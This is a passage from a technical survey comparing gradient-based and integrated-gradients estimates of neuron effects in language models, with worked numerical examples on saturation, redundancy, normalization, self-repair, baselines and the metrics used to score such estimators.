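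Experiments on image networks are consistent with this. Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern) for each of 100 images and removed them one at a time. The effects of removal had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with gradient times activation. They consider the test biased towards gradient times activation, because removing a single filter is much like taking a gradient with a large step. The test is still fair if the goal is to estimate the effect of removing single filters.

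Shrikumar and colleagues reset a tenth of a layer's neurons to their baseline activations at once and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. Completeness guarantees that the two match only if all the layer's neurons are reset. In one layer, the average error was 457.9 for conductance and 457.3 for the gradient times the difference from the baseline. The researchers measured the output before the softmax to avoid saturation, which left integration little to correct, and they warn that the two methods should not be expected to perform so similarly elsewhere.

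### Choosing a baseline

When the path runs through a neuron's activation, choosing a baseline is the same problem as choosing a replacement value for ablation. Dai and colleagues start at zero. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses a later variant of their method that measures each neuron from a baseline value that need not be zero. On a straight path, a neuron whose activation equals the baseline always scores zero, whatever its gradient. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives the example of an image of a blackbird, whose black pixels get no credit when the baseline is a black image. Similarly, a neuron whose zero activation matters to the answer scores zero if the baseline is zero. Conductance, however, can credit a neuron that rises and then falls back to its starting value, if the output was more sensitive to it on the way up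 than on the way down.

Conductance and IG-inputs need a baseline for the whole prompt, and ordinary language models have no obvious one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learns to fill in masked tokens, for which the mask is a natural baseline because it appears constantly in training. Models trained to predict the next token never learn to treat a vector of zeros as missing information. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that integrating from a zero input gave worse attributions to prompt tokens than a gradient-based score computed only at the real input, and gives as the reason that part of the path lies outside the model's training distribution. A contrasting prompt is a safer baseline because both ends of the path are then ordinary prompts, although the points in between are still blends of two tokens' vectors.

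Averages are also a problem as baselines because a layer's average activation usually differs from what the layer would compute from the previous layer's average. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong defending IG, points out that these baselines are inconsistent from layer to layer, so attributions to one layer do not add up properly to the next. A baseline of zero has the same problem with some nonlinearities, such as the sigmoid, which turns 0 into 0.5. Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose a baseline.

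### Steps and approximation error

A program cannot evaluate the gradient at every point of a path, so it averages over $m$ points. Dai and colleagues use

$$\frac{a_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{\partial P(a_i \leftarrow \tfrac{k}{m}a_i)}{\partial a_i}$$

with $m = 20$. This sum takes the gradient at the far end of each step. With $m = 1$ the only point is the actual activation, and the result is gradient times activation. In the Tokyo example, the sum for one neuron is $0.15 - 0.09/m$, which gives 0.06 with one step, 0.141 with ten and 0.1455 with twenty. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) states the general bound for this rule: if the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the path has length $\Delta$, the error is at most $L\Delta^2/2m$. Here that is exactly $0.09/m$.

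With few steps, the estimate depends on which end of each step the gradient is taken at. Arora and colleagues note that in a standard benchmark's version of IG-inputs, a single step takes the gradient on the contrasting prompt, while attribution patching takes it on the original. In the Tokyo example, a single gradient taken at the baseline would give 0.24 instead of 0.06. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step is usually more accurate, and if the gradient varies smoothly, the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a consistent result on a smooth function, where the relative error fell from 0.4% with five steps to about 0.0001% with 300.

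Language models can be much less smooth. *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (Makino, Asazuma and colleagues, 2024) applied IG to the inputs of text classifiers and measured how far the scores' sum was from $F(x) - F(x')$, as a percentage of that difference. For a large version of BERT sorting news articles, more than 60 of 100 texts came within 5% by 100 steps, and 98 did so by 1,000 steps. But the error did not fall steadily as the steps increased, and some texts had errors above 700% even with 5,000 steps. (Dividing by the difference inflates the error when the difference is small.) The gradient was close to zero along most of the path and changed sharply in a few narrow stretches, which differed from text to text. For one text, IG missed a large gradient when run with 270 steps but included it with 870.

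Makino and colleagues conclude that no fixed number of steps suits every text and recommend adding steps until the error stabilizes. Singhi and Swain (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, choose the points more carefully and report that this can reduce computation up to fourfold. Paths that start in a hidden layer may need fewer steps than paths that start at the input because they pass through fewer nonlinear operations, but the results for inputs don't show how many they need.

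Completeness provides a way to check the scores for numerical error. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the difference between the sum of the scores and the true change in output equals the numerical error in that sum. For a layer of neurons, the check takes only one extra run, with the whole layer set to its baseline. It can miss errors in individual scores, because an overestimate for one neuron can cancel an underestimate for another.

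### Do the axioms single out integrated gradients?

Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to argue for IG because they could not find an experiment that could tell a bad attribution method from a model behaving strangely. Besides completeness, they required that an input with no effect on the output get a score of zero, that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks be the same weighted sum of the two networks' scores, and that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. They claimed that only path methods satisfy all four requirements, citing a theorem by Friedman (2004) on sharing the cost of a project. They added that IG is the only path method that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values.

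Lundstrom and colleagues showed that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem assumes that costs never fall when someone asks for more, and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. But then a path that doubles back on itself also satisfies the four requirements, although the theorem covers only paths on which each input moves in one direction. Lundstrom and colleagues fix this by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls as any input moves from its baseline towards its actual value, no input may get a negative score. The methods that satisfy this axiom and the four requirements are weighted averages over one-directional paths.

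That family is still large, and requiring equal treatment of interchangeable inputs does not narrow it to IG. Lundstrom and colleagues cite work by Lerma and Lucas (2021), who found other single paths that treat such inputs equally. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages the results over every possible order, also satisfies the axioms. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and actual values of 1 and 3, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley–Shubik gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proposes four sets of axioms that do single out IG.

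These results are about inputs and apply only partly to neurons. They cover the case where a layer's activations move in a straight line, if its neurons are treated as the inputs to the rest of the model. They support conductance less well, because a neuron's activation can rise and then fall as the prompt moves steadily from its baseline. The axiom that repairs the theorem can therefore exclude conductance as a way of scoring neurons.

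Apollo Research adds an axiom to the original four. If a layer's coordinates are rotated so that its activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis should get all the credit, since the others are at zero. Only a straight path from the baseline satisfies this for every rotation. The motivation is that hidden layers have no preferred coordinates. This is reasonable for the residual stream, but the argument is weaker for neurons because the nonlinearity gives them preferred coordinates. The proof also assumes Friedman's theorem, so it needs the repair that Lundstrom and colleagues supplied.

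In the comments on the post, one sceptic rejected completeness, arguing that no sensible method can provide it. A defender replied that scores without a fixed total would hardly count as attributions. Removing both of the invented neurons lowers the output by 0.70, but the effects of removing each one alone add up to 0 in one model and 1.40 in the other, so no method can satisfy completeness and also report those individual effects.

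## When do the two estimates disagree, and which is wrong?

Gradient times activation and integrated gradients (IG) with a baseline of zero give the same number when the output metric is a linear function of the activations. They differ when the metric responds nonlinearly to a neuron, or when one neuron's effect depends on the values of others. In two small examples, one for each case, an estimate that is badly wrong about one quantity is right about another.

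### A neuron on the flat part of its curve

Suppose the probability of "Tokyo" depends on one neuron's activation $a$ through

$$P(a) = \sigma(4a-2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ is flat where its output is near 0 or 1 and steep in between. On this prompt the activation is 3, so the probability is 0.99995. The gradient is $4P(1-P)$, or about 0.00018, and gradient times activation is about 0.0005. Setting the activation to zero lowers the probability by 0.88, to 0.12. One-neuron IG with a baseline of zero also gives 0.88, because it always equals the fall under zero ablation. Gradient times activation underestimates the effect of removing the neuron by a factor of about 1,600.

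For small changes it is IG that misleads. Dividing IG by the distance of 3 gives the average slope along the path, 0.29, which is about 1,600 times the slope at the actual activation. Predictions from the two slopes compare with the true change as follows:

| Activation moves from 3 to | True change in probability | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from IG's average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
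| 3.1 | +0.000015 | +0.000018 | +0.029 |
| 2.9 | −0.000022 | −0.000018 | −0.029 |
| 2 | −0.0024 | −0.00018 | −0.29 |
| 1 | −0.12 | −0.00036 | −0.59 |
| 0 | −0.88 | −0.00054 | −0.88 |

At an activation of 3.1, the average slope predicts a probability of 1.03, which is impossible. The gradient gives the correct local slope and IG gives the correct effect of zero ablation, but neither estimates the effect of a change of one or two units well.

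The flatness in this example comes entirely from the metric. The log odds of $P$ are $4a-2$, which is linear in $a$, so with log odds as the metric, gradient times activation, IG and the measured fall are all 12. Using log probability does not fix the gradient estimate, which is still 0.0005 when the measured fall is 2.13.

Saturation this strong seems uncommon for single neurons over small shifts. Zhao and colleagues shifted 100 randomly chosen neurons per prompt by up to 2 units in either direction, and counted a neuron as linear if the shifts and the changes in probability had a correlation of at least 0.95. Between 92% and 97% of the neurons passed in six of the seven models, but only 65% did in Qwen2.5-7B. A neuron can still pass if its effect is somewhat curved. If a shift of $\delta$ changes the probability by $0.02\delta - 0.005\delta^2$, the correlation is 0.97 and the neuron passes,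 but for a shift of −2 the gradient predicts a fall of 0.04 when the true fall is 0.06. The test also doesn't cover removing a neuron whose activation is well above 2.

### Two neurons that can replace each other

For the second example, let the metric be

$$f(a,b) = a + b - ab, \qquad a = b = 1$$

If $a$ and $b$ were the probabilities of two independent events, $f$ would be the probability that at least one happens. This is a smooth version of the earlier example, where either of two neurons was enough for the answer, and the scores follow the same pattern. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1-b = 0$ at every value of $a$, so gradient times activation and one-neuron IG are both zero. Zero is the correct effect for removing $a$ alone, but removing both neurons takes $f$ from 1 to 0.

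If both neurons rise together from zero, so that $a = b = t$, the gradient for each is $1-t$, and IG gives each neuron the average, 0.5. But no single intervention has an effect of 0.5. Removing $a$ doesn't change the output while $b$ is present and lowers it by 1 once $b$ is gone, and the score is the average of these two effects. The score also depends on the path. If $a$ rises to 1 before $b$ starts to move, IG gives $a$ a score of 1 and $b$ a score of 0.

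The two estimates can disagree even when the neurons are only partly redundant. With both activations at 0.9, $f$ is 0.99. Removing one neuron lowers $f$ by 0.09, exactly as gradient times activation predicts. Removing both lowers it by 0.99, more than five times the sum of the two individual effects. IG along the joint path gives each neuron 0.495.

### Saturated softmax

Attention weights, like the output probability, can follow an S-shaped curve. In an attention block, each position compares its query vector with a key vector from every position it can read. A softmax turns the resulting scores into weights, which determine how much information the block copies from each position. When only one key varies, its weight is a logistic function of its score. At a weight of 0.999, the slope of that function is about 0.001, even though a different key might bring the weight close to zero.

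In 2024, Kramár and colleagues identified this as one of two reasons attribution patching misses important components. Their remedy, the QK fix, recomputes the softmax exactly with the replaced key or query and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes. On a factual prompt in Pythia-12B, the QK fix accounted for most of their improvement in ranking the parts of attention heads.

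The QK fix does not apply directly to neurons, because a neuron's output doesn't go straight into a softmax. But a neuron can affect the answer by changing the keys or queries of a later block, and backpropagation then multiplies its gradient by the same tiny slope. The gradient shrinks in the same way when the neuron acts through a later neuron that is on a flat part of its nonlinearity. Attention can also produce the redundancy of the second example. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradient of an attention score is close to zero when the positions with large weights carry similar information.

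### Normalization

Transformers also rescale the residual stream, and this changes what a removal does to the logits. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, consider a component in the last layer, so that nothing except the final normalization can respond to its removal. The logit $z$ of the correct token changes by

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

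where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors that the normalization uses before and after the removal, and $\Delta D$ is the change in the component's own contribution to the logit. Removing a component usually shrinks the stream, so $S/S'$ is greater than 1 and the rescaling amplifies what remains. Suppose the logit is 15, the component contributed 0.5, and the ratio is 1.02. The amplification adds 0.30 and the lost contribution takes away 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50.

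Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for an attention head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens to which the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% with mean ablation, and on all of them with zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it.

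Backpropagation runs through normalization, so the gradient includes the rescaling caused by a small change, and normalization does not necessarily make it wrong. Both the gradient and the measured effect of removing a neuron can therefore be smaller than the neuron's direct contribution. The two differ when removing the neuron changes the residual stream substantially.

One proposed correction holds the divisor constant during the backward pass. Kramár and colleagues tested this in a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. If a replacement turns the vector (1, 0) into (0, 1), holding the divisor constant gives the exact answer, while the ordinary linear estimate gives (1, 1). But if the replacement turns (1, 0) into (0.9, 0.1), holding the divisor constant gives about eight times the error of the ordinary estimate. Since a single neuron usually changes the stream only slightly,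 holding the divisor constant would generally make the estimated effect of removing the neuron less accurate.

### Effects that cancel

The other cause of missed components in Kramár and colleagues' analysis is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. A neuron can affect the output directly, by adding its vector to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that read the stream. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimates are −0.99 for the indirect effect and 0.01 for the total, which is a tenth of the true total.

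To find such neurons, Kramár and colleagues run one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. They add the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divide by one less than the number of layers, because the pass that blocks the neuron's own layer gives 0. This method is called GradDrop, and attribution patching with both GradDrop and the QK fix is called AtP*. In the example, suppose the model has 36 layers and the whole indirect effect goes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and each of the other 34 passes gives 0.01. The final score is 1.34/35, or 0.038. That is nearly four times the original estimate but well below the true 0.10, so GradDrop can improve the neuron's rank without giving an accurate effect size.

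Kramár and colleagues tested this on the neurons of Pythia-12B, using one prompt about the country of Barcelona and another about the country of Beijing. Plain attribution patching badly underestimated a few important neurons, and GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three worst cases. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so indirect effects had cancelled most of it. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused that underestimate, it must have been between two indirect routes.

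Only a small minority of neurons were badly underrated, and cancellation tended to depend on the particular prompts. When Kramár and colleagues averaged over 100 pairs of prompts that called for "a" or "an", GradDrop helped less. They therefore recommend GradDrop for neurons on a single pair of prompts and plain attribution patching for neurons on a larger set of pairs. GradDrop also takes more computation, since it needs as many additional backward passes as the model has layers, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results.

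They also propose a check for neurons that the estimate has missed. After setting aside the top-ranked neurons, a researcher patches many random subsets of the rest, including each neuron with a probability of 1% or 3%. If subsets that contain a neuron have about the same average effect as subsets without it, the neuron's own effect is probably small. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect still missing. This offers some protection when gradients are used as a first filter, but the limit applies only to individual effects. For the redundant pair $a + b - ab$, a 3% inclusion probability gives each neuron an expected effect of only 0.03, although removing both would lower the output by 1.

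### Self-repair

Later parts of a model can also compensate for a removed component, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measure it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed component's direct contribution. If an attention head directly contributed 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda removed one attention head at a time from several models, using up to a million tokens of text. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the removal (self-repair), but usually only in part, and the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalization. Some of the rest comes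 from a few "erasure" neurons, which normally cancel part of what earlier components wrote and cancel less when that output is missing. Because these experiments removed heads, the size of the effect may be different for single neurons.

Self-repair makes the gradient and IG disagree only if the compensation is nonlinear. If a later component compensates for a fixed 60% of any reduction, the gradient includes this and correctly predicts the effect of removal. But suppose a neuron adds 1 to a logit per unit of activation, and a backup component does nothing until the activation falls below 1, then compensates for all of the shortfall below that point. At an activation of 2, gradient times activation is 2, but zero ablation lowers the logit by only 1, and one-neuron IG gives 1. The gradient estimate is therefore too large when a backup starts late, whereas saturation made it too small. Overestimates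 are easier to correct, because measuring the effects of the top-ranked neurons directly reveals this error.

Scoring neurons only on their direct effect, which can be calculated for every neuron with little compute, would avoid self-repair. Kramár and colleagues point out that this leaves out neurons that act only through later components. These include every neuron at a token position before the last.

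### Where integrated gradients goes wrong

Exact one-neuron IG depends only on the two ends of its path, so unusual activations between them do not make it wrong about the removal effect, but the baseline itself may be a problem. Suppose the neuron in the first example stays between 2 and 4 on every ordinary prompt. Then 99.7% of its IG score of 0.88 comes from activations below 2, which the model never produces on those prompts. The score correctly predicts the effect of zero ablation, so Heimersheim and Nanda's objection to zero ablation also applies to the score. Kramár and colleagues define a component's effect using only values from another real prompt, which excludes both zero and mean ablation. Even a value that is normal for the neuron may never occur together with the other activations on the prompt.

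When many neurons move together, the intermediate points on the path also matter, because the gradients there determine how IG divides the credit among the neurons. If two neurons are always either both on or both off, training has given the model no reason to behave sensibly when both are half on. The joint path passes through that state, so the gradients there affect both neurons' scores.

The baseline can also change the score by orders of magnitude. In the first example, the same neuron on the same prompt gets these scores:

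| Baseline | IG | Gradient times distance from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.0004 |
| 2.5 | 0.0003 | 0.00009 |
| 4 | −0.00004 | −0.0002 |

Each IG score is correct for its own replacement value. A researcher who patches in 2.5 from a contrasting prompt would correctly find that the neuron hardly matters, and the gradient and IG would nearly agree. The two differ greatly only when the baseline lies beyond the steep part of the curve.

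With too few steps, IG still has part of the plain gradient's error. In this example, the exact value is 0.88, and Dai and colleagues' sum gives 0.0005 with one step, 0.43 with three, 0.81 with ten and 0.85 with twenty. Arora and colleagues replace IG with RelP, a method that modifies the backward pass, because they say IG is noisy in deep models and takes too much computation to estimate accurately. As evidence of the noise, they cite Makino and colleagues' study of text classifiers, which did not test paths through neurons.

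IG can also give a near-zero score to a neuron with a steep slope. Suppose the neuron from the first example has an activation of 0.05 on another prompt, where the probability is 0.14. The slope is now 0.49, about 2,700 times its slope at an activation of 3, and raising the activation by 0.5 would take the probability to 0.55. But IG with a zero baseline is only 0.023, compared with 0.88 before. Gradient times activation is 0.024, so integration does not cause the low score. Both methods multiply a slope by the distance to the baseline, which is only 0.05 here. This may be one reason Zhao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between IG and measured slopes.

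### Removing many neurons at once

Scores for individual neurons are less reliable for predicting the effect of changing many neurons together. Zhao and colleagues predicted the effect of shifting up to 4,096 randomly chosen neurons by adding up their estimated slopes. With shifts of up to 0.5, the correlation between predicted and actual changes fell as the number of neurons grew, but stayed at 0.7 or above. With shifts of up to 2, the correlation was somewhat above 0.5 for 4,096 neurons in Llama2-7B.

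The problem is more serious in sparse activation, a way of saving computation by switching off a large share of a model's neurons for each token. At the MLSys conference in 2026, Song, Yin and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, reported that switching off neurons in earlier layers changes the scores in later ones, so a neuron that looked unimportant at first may become necessary. The changes were larger for feed-forward neurons than for attention heads. Recomputing the scores after each layer would deal with this, but Song and colleagues consider the additional forward and backward passes too expensive. They instead correct gradient times activation with one extra term:

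$$\text{corrected score}_i = a_i S_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|a_i|\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k S_k^2}$$

The sum covers all neurons in the layer. The square root times $|a_i|$ is their upper bound on the error that switching off neuron $i$ causes in the choice of neurons in a later layer. They use half of this bound because the errors they measured in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, clustered around 0.47 of it.

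The importance scores were tested by keeping only the top-ranked neurons in each feed-forward layer of Phi-2 and having the model answer questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. Its answers were graded with BLEU, which compares the wording of an answer with a reference answer. The full model had a BLEU of 33.9.

| Neurons kept | Size of activation | IG | Gradient times activation | Corrected score |
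|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.1 | 15.8 | 17.6 | 27.3 |
| 50% | 24.1 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 33.2 |
| 80% | 24.3 | 26.2 | 24.3 | 37.5 |

IG and gradient times activation perform about equally well. This doesn't establish that the first-order estimate is accurate, though Song and colleagues take it as a sign that it is. Both scores rate neurons one at a time, and even a perfect measurement of each neuron's individual effect could be a poor way to choose which half of a layer to switch off. In the redundant pair, each neuron has an individual effect of exactly zero, so a ranking by individual effect would discard both.

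The corrected score does much better in this test, but the theory behind it does not fully explain why. For the pair $a + b - ab$, both gradients are zero, so the correction is also zero and both neurons would still be discarded. Song and colleagues intended to correct only for dependence between layers. Their proof also assumes that gradient times activation has the same total in every layer. This is true if the layers in between are linear and have no constant terms, but not in general. For the pair above, the total is 0 across the two neurons and 1 for their output.

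The size of the correction is also puzzling. Each feed-forward layer of Phi-2 has 10,240 neurons. If their gradients are similar in size, the added term is about 50 times as large as gradient times activation, so the corrected ranking should nearly match a ranking by activation size. But with half the neurons kept, ranking by activation size scored 24.1, while the corrected ranking scored 33.2. Either a few neurons have far larger gradients than the rest, or something other than the stated theory explains the gain.

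Song and colleagues report that up to 70% of neurons can be switched off with less than 5% loss of accuracy. At best, the 5% figure is right if it means BLEU points. When they switched off 60% of the neurons and attention heads in Llama-3-8B, the BLEU score fell from 26.5 to 21.7, a drop of 4.8 points and a relative loss of 18%.

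## How is an estimator's accuracy scored?

Researchers check an estimator's accuracy against direct measurements in several ways. Some compare the estimated and measured numbers neuron by neuron. Others check only whether the neurons with the largest measured effects rank near the top of the estimates. Still others keep or remove a whole set of high-scoring neurons and record how the model's answers change. An estimator can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

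### Agreement with measured values

Suppose researchers have measured the slopes or removal effects $t_1,\dots,t_n$ of $n$ neurons, and an estimator gives $e_1,\dots,e_n$. Two common scores are the Pearson correlation and the mean absolute error:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2\,\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}, \qquad \mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |e_i - t_i|$$

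Here $\bar e$ and $\bar t$ are averages. The correlation is 1 when the estimates, plotted against the measured values, form a rising straight line, however steep. The mean absolute error is the average distance between estimate and measurement.

A rank correlation uses only the order of the neurons. Spearman's version is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's version counts the pairs of neurons that the two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Sign agreement is the share of neurons for which the estimate has the right sign. Zhao and colleagues found positive slopes for between 49% and 52% of neurons in each of their seven models, so guessing gives a sign agreement of about 50%.

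These scores can conflict even for four neurons. Let the true slopes be 1, −1, 2 and −2:

| Estimator | Estimates | Correlation | Spearman | Mean absolute error | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −3, 6, −6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 100% |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 75% |
| Always zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined | undefined | 1.5 | 0% |

A multiplies every slope by three, so it has a perfect correlation but the largest error, twice that of an estimator that always returns zero. A is still the better estimator for most purposes, because measuring a single neuron is enough to find the factor of three, and dividing by it would make every estimate exact. Rescaling cannot make B's estimates exact, because B gives the same value to neurons with slopes of 1, −1 and 2.

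Pearson and Spearman correlations do not show whether estimates have the right magnitude, because tripling every estimate would leave both correlations unchanged. Researchers sometimes draw conclusions about magnitude from them anyway. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching estimates with measured patching effects for the layers of robot-control models. For one model, GR00T N1.7, the Pearson correlation was 0.946 and the Spearman correlation 0.972, from which the paper concludes that the estimates closely match the effects in magnitude as well as in order.

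Fitting a line to the measured effects, plotted against the estimates, does not show whether the estimates have the right scale either, because the slope of a least-squares line also depends on the correlation. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the measurements divided by that of the estimates. Syed and colleagues' earlier finding that attribution patching roughly doubles effects is based on a fitted slope of 0.531. Their R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio of standard deviations was about 1.02, which means the estimates and measurements were almost equally spread out. The low slope therefore reflects scatter in the estimates rather than a general twofold error of scale.

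### Many tiny effects and a few large ones

Most neurons have very small effects on any given answer, so the mean absolute error favours estimators that shrink towards zero. An estimator that returns the same number for every neuron minimises this error by returning the median, which is close to zero because there are about as many positive slopes as negative ones.

Suppose 990 neurons have slopes of either 0.001 or -0.001, and ten have slopes of 0.1. An estimator that always returns zero has a mean absolute error of 0.002. A second estimator is off by 0.003 for every neuron, in a random direction. Its mean absolute error is 50% higher, but it perfectly separates the ten important neurons from the rest.

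Wrong signs can also cancel out the benefit of getting the sizes right. If an estimator returns the correct size of every slope but picks the sign at random, it is exactly right half the time and off by twice the slope's size the other half. Its average error is the same as if it always returned zero.

The correlation has the opposite weakness, because a few neurons with large effects can determine it. Suppose 999 neurons have effects of 0.001 in either direction and one has an effect of 0.5. If an estimator gets the large effect right but guesses the signs of the others, its correlation is 0.996. If it instead gets the other 999 right but returns zero for the large one, its correlation is 0.06. A rank correlation would be about 0 in the first case and nearly 1 in the second.

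Zhang and Wang reduce the influence of tiny effects by scoring only the five components with the largest measured effects, a set $T_5$, and dividing by the range of all the measured effects:

$$\text{top-5 relative error} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i\in T_5}|e_i-t_i|}{\max_j t_j-\min_j t_j}$$

The reported error depends heavily on the choice of metric. For attention heads in Pythia-410M, the reported median relative error across all heads and prompts was 4.1% in one test with 55 prompts. The highest top-5 relative error mentioned earlier, 69%, was for the same model on 55 factual prompts.

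### Converting units

IG is in units of the output metric, while a slope is in units of the metric per unit of activation, so their absolute errors can be compared only after converting them to the same units. Suppose the output is linear in a neuron, with a slope of 0.02, an activation of 3 and a baseline of zero. IG is 0.06, which is exactly the change in output from the baseline. Compared directly with the slope, it appears to be off by 0.04, but dividing it by 3, the distance between the activation and the baseline, gives the slope of 0.02.

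Comparing IG scores with slopes without converting them first can distort correlations as well as absolute errors. If three such neurons all have a slope of 0.02 but their activations are −3, 0.1 and 3, their IG scores are −0.06, 0.002 and 0.06. Each neuron has its own conversion factor, so unconverted scores can differ from the slopes in order and sign. However, conversion can magnify numerical errors near the baseline. For a neuron with an activation of 0.01, an error of 0.0001 in IG becomes an error of 0.01 in the slope.

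Zhao and colleagues score IG against measured slopes and don't mention converting between the two. If they made no conversion and typical activations are well below 1 in size, IG would be much smaller than the slope for most neurons, and its mean absolute error would be low partly for that reason. Their errors for Llama2-7B are around a millionth of a unit of probability per unit of activation, but we can't judge whether that is small without knowing the size of a typical slope.

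### Finding the largest effects

Researchers who want a shortlist of neurons care mainly about the top of the ranking. If $T_k$ contains the $k$ neurons with the largest measured effects and $E_m$ the $m$ neurons with the largest estimates, usually in absolute value, then

$$\text{overlap at } k = \frac{|T_k\cap E_k|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T_k\cap E_m|}{k}$$

With recall, the shortlist can be longer than the set of neurons it is supposed to contain, which makes sense if a researcher plans to measure every neuron on the shortlist.

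These scores can improve while a rank correlation stays the same. Zhang and Wang describe an attention head in GPT-2 that had the seventh-largest measured effect on a task about choosing the right name. Attribution patching ranked it 27th, estimating its effect at 0.17 instead of 0.77. Their second-order correction moved it up to 12th and raised the overlap at 20 from 95% to 100%, but Kendall's correlation over all 144 heads went from 0.568 to 0.567. Kendall's correlation compares the order of every pair of heads. If only 20 of the 144 heads matter, 74% of the pairs consist of two heads that don't, and the order within those pairs is mostly noise. With 1,000 important neurons in Llama2-7B, over 99% of pairs would consist of two unimportant neurons.

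*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports the same pattern for heads in Llama-3.1-70B. Attribution patching agreed well with measured patching on the size of effects and on which heads ranked highest, but less well on the full ranking. The paper therefore uses the estimate to select heads and does not treat the two full rankings as interchangeable.

Kramár and colleagues measure neurons in order from the highest estimate to the lowest, and count the forward passes needed to find all of the true top $K$. A perfect ranking needs $K$ measurements. One badly underrated neuron can dominate this score. If 99 of the top 100 neurons are among the first 120 estimates and the last is in 50,000th place, finding all 100 takes about 50,000 passes, but finding 90 takes at most 120. They also report the number of passes needed to find 90% of the top $K$.

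To get a single number, they divide the cost $C_K$ by $K$ and take a weighted geometric mean:

$$\exp\left(\frac{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}\ln (C_K/K)}{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}}\right)$$

The weights give similar importance to the top 10, the top 100 and the top 1,000. A score of 1 is perfect. The score depends only on the ranking and the computation needed to produce it. Kramár and colleagues present no evidence about how close their estimates are to the true effect sizes.

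### Scoring a set of neurons

A set of components that supposedly performs a task is called a circuit. Let $m(M)$ be the average output metric of the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ its value when everything is ablated, $m(C)$ its value when only the circuit $C$ is left intact, and $m(\overline{C})$ its value when only the circuit is ablated. Arora and colleagues use two scores, with mean ablation:

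$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (This completeness is unrelated to the axiom of the same name.) Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything ablated, 4 with only the circuit intact, and 2 with only the circuit ablated. Then faithfulness is 0.75 and completeness is 0.25. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out neurons that lower the logit difference.

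The two invented pairs of neurons from earlier show why both scores are necessary:

| Circuit | Either neuron is enough | Both neurons are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Faithfulness 1, completeness 1 | Faithfulness 0, completeness 0 |
| Both neurons | Faithfulness 1, completeness 0 | Faithfulness 1, completeness 0 |

If either of two neurons is enough for a task, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, and only its completeness score shows that the backup is missing. If the task needs both neurons, that same circuit has perfect completeness but cannot do the task.

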